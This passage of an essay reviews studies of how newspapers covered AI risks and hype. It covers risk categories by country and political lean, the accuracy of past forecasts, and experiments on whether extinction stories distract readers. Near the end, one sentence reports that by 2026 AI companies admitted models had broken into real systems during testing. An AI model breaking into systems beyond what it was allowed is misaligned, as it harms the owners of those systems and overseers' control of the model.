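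Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini, did the labeling. Human checkers rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords for each moral and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. However, the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly. AI news also covers OpenAI and Google, which built the models. Nothing suggests that either model was biased toward the company that built it, but a study of AI coverage would ideally check for this.

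### Which dangers reach the page

If editors favored the most alarming stories, the risk of AI wiping out humanity should get more coverage than less dramatic risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles that reported harms or risks from AI, published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarize each negative effect and sort it into one of seven categories. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy on 300 examples that they had also sorted by hand.

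Two categories of risk were the most common in most countries. One covered social, economic and environmental harm, such as inequality, and appeared in 45% of South African articles, 37% of American ones and 25% of Israeli ones. The other covered deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, and ranged from 31% of articles in the United States to 39% in Australia. The category for failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems themselves, including loss of human control, appeared in 20% of American articles.

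*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, used different categories and covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Threats to humanity's existence ranked fifth of the six categories, ahead of only environmental harm. This is strong evidence against the computer scientists' complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots.

Coverage of smaller, more personal harms was scarcer than the Sydney story might suggest. In the six-country study, people's reliance on AI and the loss of human judgment, which are risks for someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist, appeared in only 9% of articles.

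Political lean made a large difference among American outlets. Allaham and colleagues classified 69 of them using an independent site's ratings. An article could report several kinds of risk, so the columns below don't add up to 100%.

| Risk reported | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
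| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets could also mean different things by the same risk. In articles on discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color, while left-wing outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. On the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote more about human extinction, and left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable models and weak safeguards.

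Advertisers have no obvious reason to want this kind of slant. It looks more like Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which rival newspapers cater to readers who already disagree. AI coverage may be slanted this way partly because outlets can connect AI to older arguments about race, speech and political bias, on which their readers have firm views.

Allaham and colleagues started from articles that reported harm, so they couldn't measure how much of AI coverage was negative. They could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Right-wing outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles. Their sample and Piper and Pearman's both end in autumn 2024, so neither study includes coverage of Claude Mythos or the break-ins of 2026.

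### Why tone does not show hype

Hype means claims that go beyond the evidence, so an article's tone doesn't show whether it contains hype. Even a frightening article may exaggerate what a product can do. Vicsek and colleagues therefore looked separately for grand promises and for statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Most articles had neither, but disappointment was more common than grand promises. About 53% of all the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses.

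Vicsek and colleagues present this coverage as fairly sober and focused on everyday uses instead of speculation. That was a fair description by the standards of 2022. By late 2026, enough had happened to judge the articles as forecasts too.

Some of the critical stories hold up as reporting. In July 2021 the *Times* asked what had happened to Watson, IBM's much-advertised AI system, and called it a "sobering example" of technological hype. Watson had disappointed, whatever other companies built later, but it was a poor guide to AI in general.

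The broader advice to expect less now looks mistaken. The *Journal* article that Hao co-wrote reported on 29 June 2022 that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations". OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. In a 2021 *Journal* article, Christopher Mims described experts' worry that the term "artificial intelligence" encouraged the kind of hype that had led to past "AI winters", or periods of disappointment. Companies probably were exaggerating what their products could do, but no winter followed.

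Some articles in the 2021–22 sample welcomed slow progress because it meant that AI would help programmers without replacing them. Progress has not been slow since then. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, computing tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). The same month, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof, found by Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Whether programmers lose their jobs depends on more than the pace of progress.

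Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, wrote in the *Post* in June 2022 that they had warned the company people might believe its AI was sentient. They were right about this. They also urged engineers to build models for particular tasks instead of claiming to create "über-intelligence", but the largest advances after 2022 came from general models.

Some statements that coders would count as grandiose were closer to the truth than cautious ones. A *Journal* article about Amazon teaching its Alexa assistant to copy dead people's voices included the line "we are unquestionably living in the golden era of AI". It sounded like a sales pitch, but it was a better forecast than most of the cautious articles offered. That same month, a *Post* columnist wondered whether humans had made "something we cannot govern". The Google chatbot that prompted the column was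 not ungovernable, but by 2026 AI companies were admitting that models had broken into real systems during testing.

Reporters had good reasons to doubt invested sources, who promised a great deal in 2021 that never arrived. But skepticism about one company's product too easily became a low estimate of the whole technology. Vicsek told Corvinus University that generative AI was technologically mature well before 2022 and that the press had paid it relatively little attention. "Mature" is an overstatement, since Bing's chatbot was still getting the year wrong in February 2023. But OpenAI had shown in 2019 that GPT-2 could write a coherent story, and the three newspapers published fewer AI articles after that year.

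Commercial pressures don't explain this mistake well, because advertisers, AI companies and editors who wanted clicks would all have liked more excited coverage. Reporters' routines probably explain it better. Of the 208 articles, 90% concentrated on the present, and an article about what a system gets wrong today easily leaves the impression that it will still get it wrong in five years.

### Do stories about extinction distract readers?

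Some critics argue that stories about AI destroying humanity distract readers from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits AI companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such stories distract people, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

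Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a short opening text, one group on AI as a catastrophe, one on its present harms and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe slightly higher than people who read nothing, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table compares the two groups' ratings of present harms.

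| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from chance. If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers should be negative. With 69 hypotheses, a 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms even if no headline had any effect. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the only clear result in the table was the rise of 0.18 in February.

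Only the drop of 0.42 in May favors the critics, and after the correction it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment repeated the question and found no drop. A simple average of the two results would be a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is too small to be much of a distraction. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

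The experiments are limited as evidence about the press. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, while newspaper readers see such headlines for years. Hoes and Gilardi also had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in subject. The headlines about catastrophe were therefore sober, and a tabloid headline about a "psycho chatbot" might affect people differently.

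*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of the distraction argument. But it notes that they don't show whether talk of catastrophe diverts research money, expertise or regulators' attention.

Newsrooms face a similar limit, because a reporter who spends a month on extinction risk can't spend that month on mortgage software. Existential threats ranked fifth of six risks in the 27-country count, so they can't have displaced much coverage of other dangers by 2024. A better test would follow individual AI reporters over several years and record which topics each dropped when they began to cover catastrophe.
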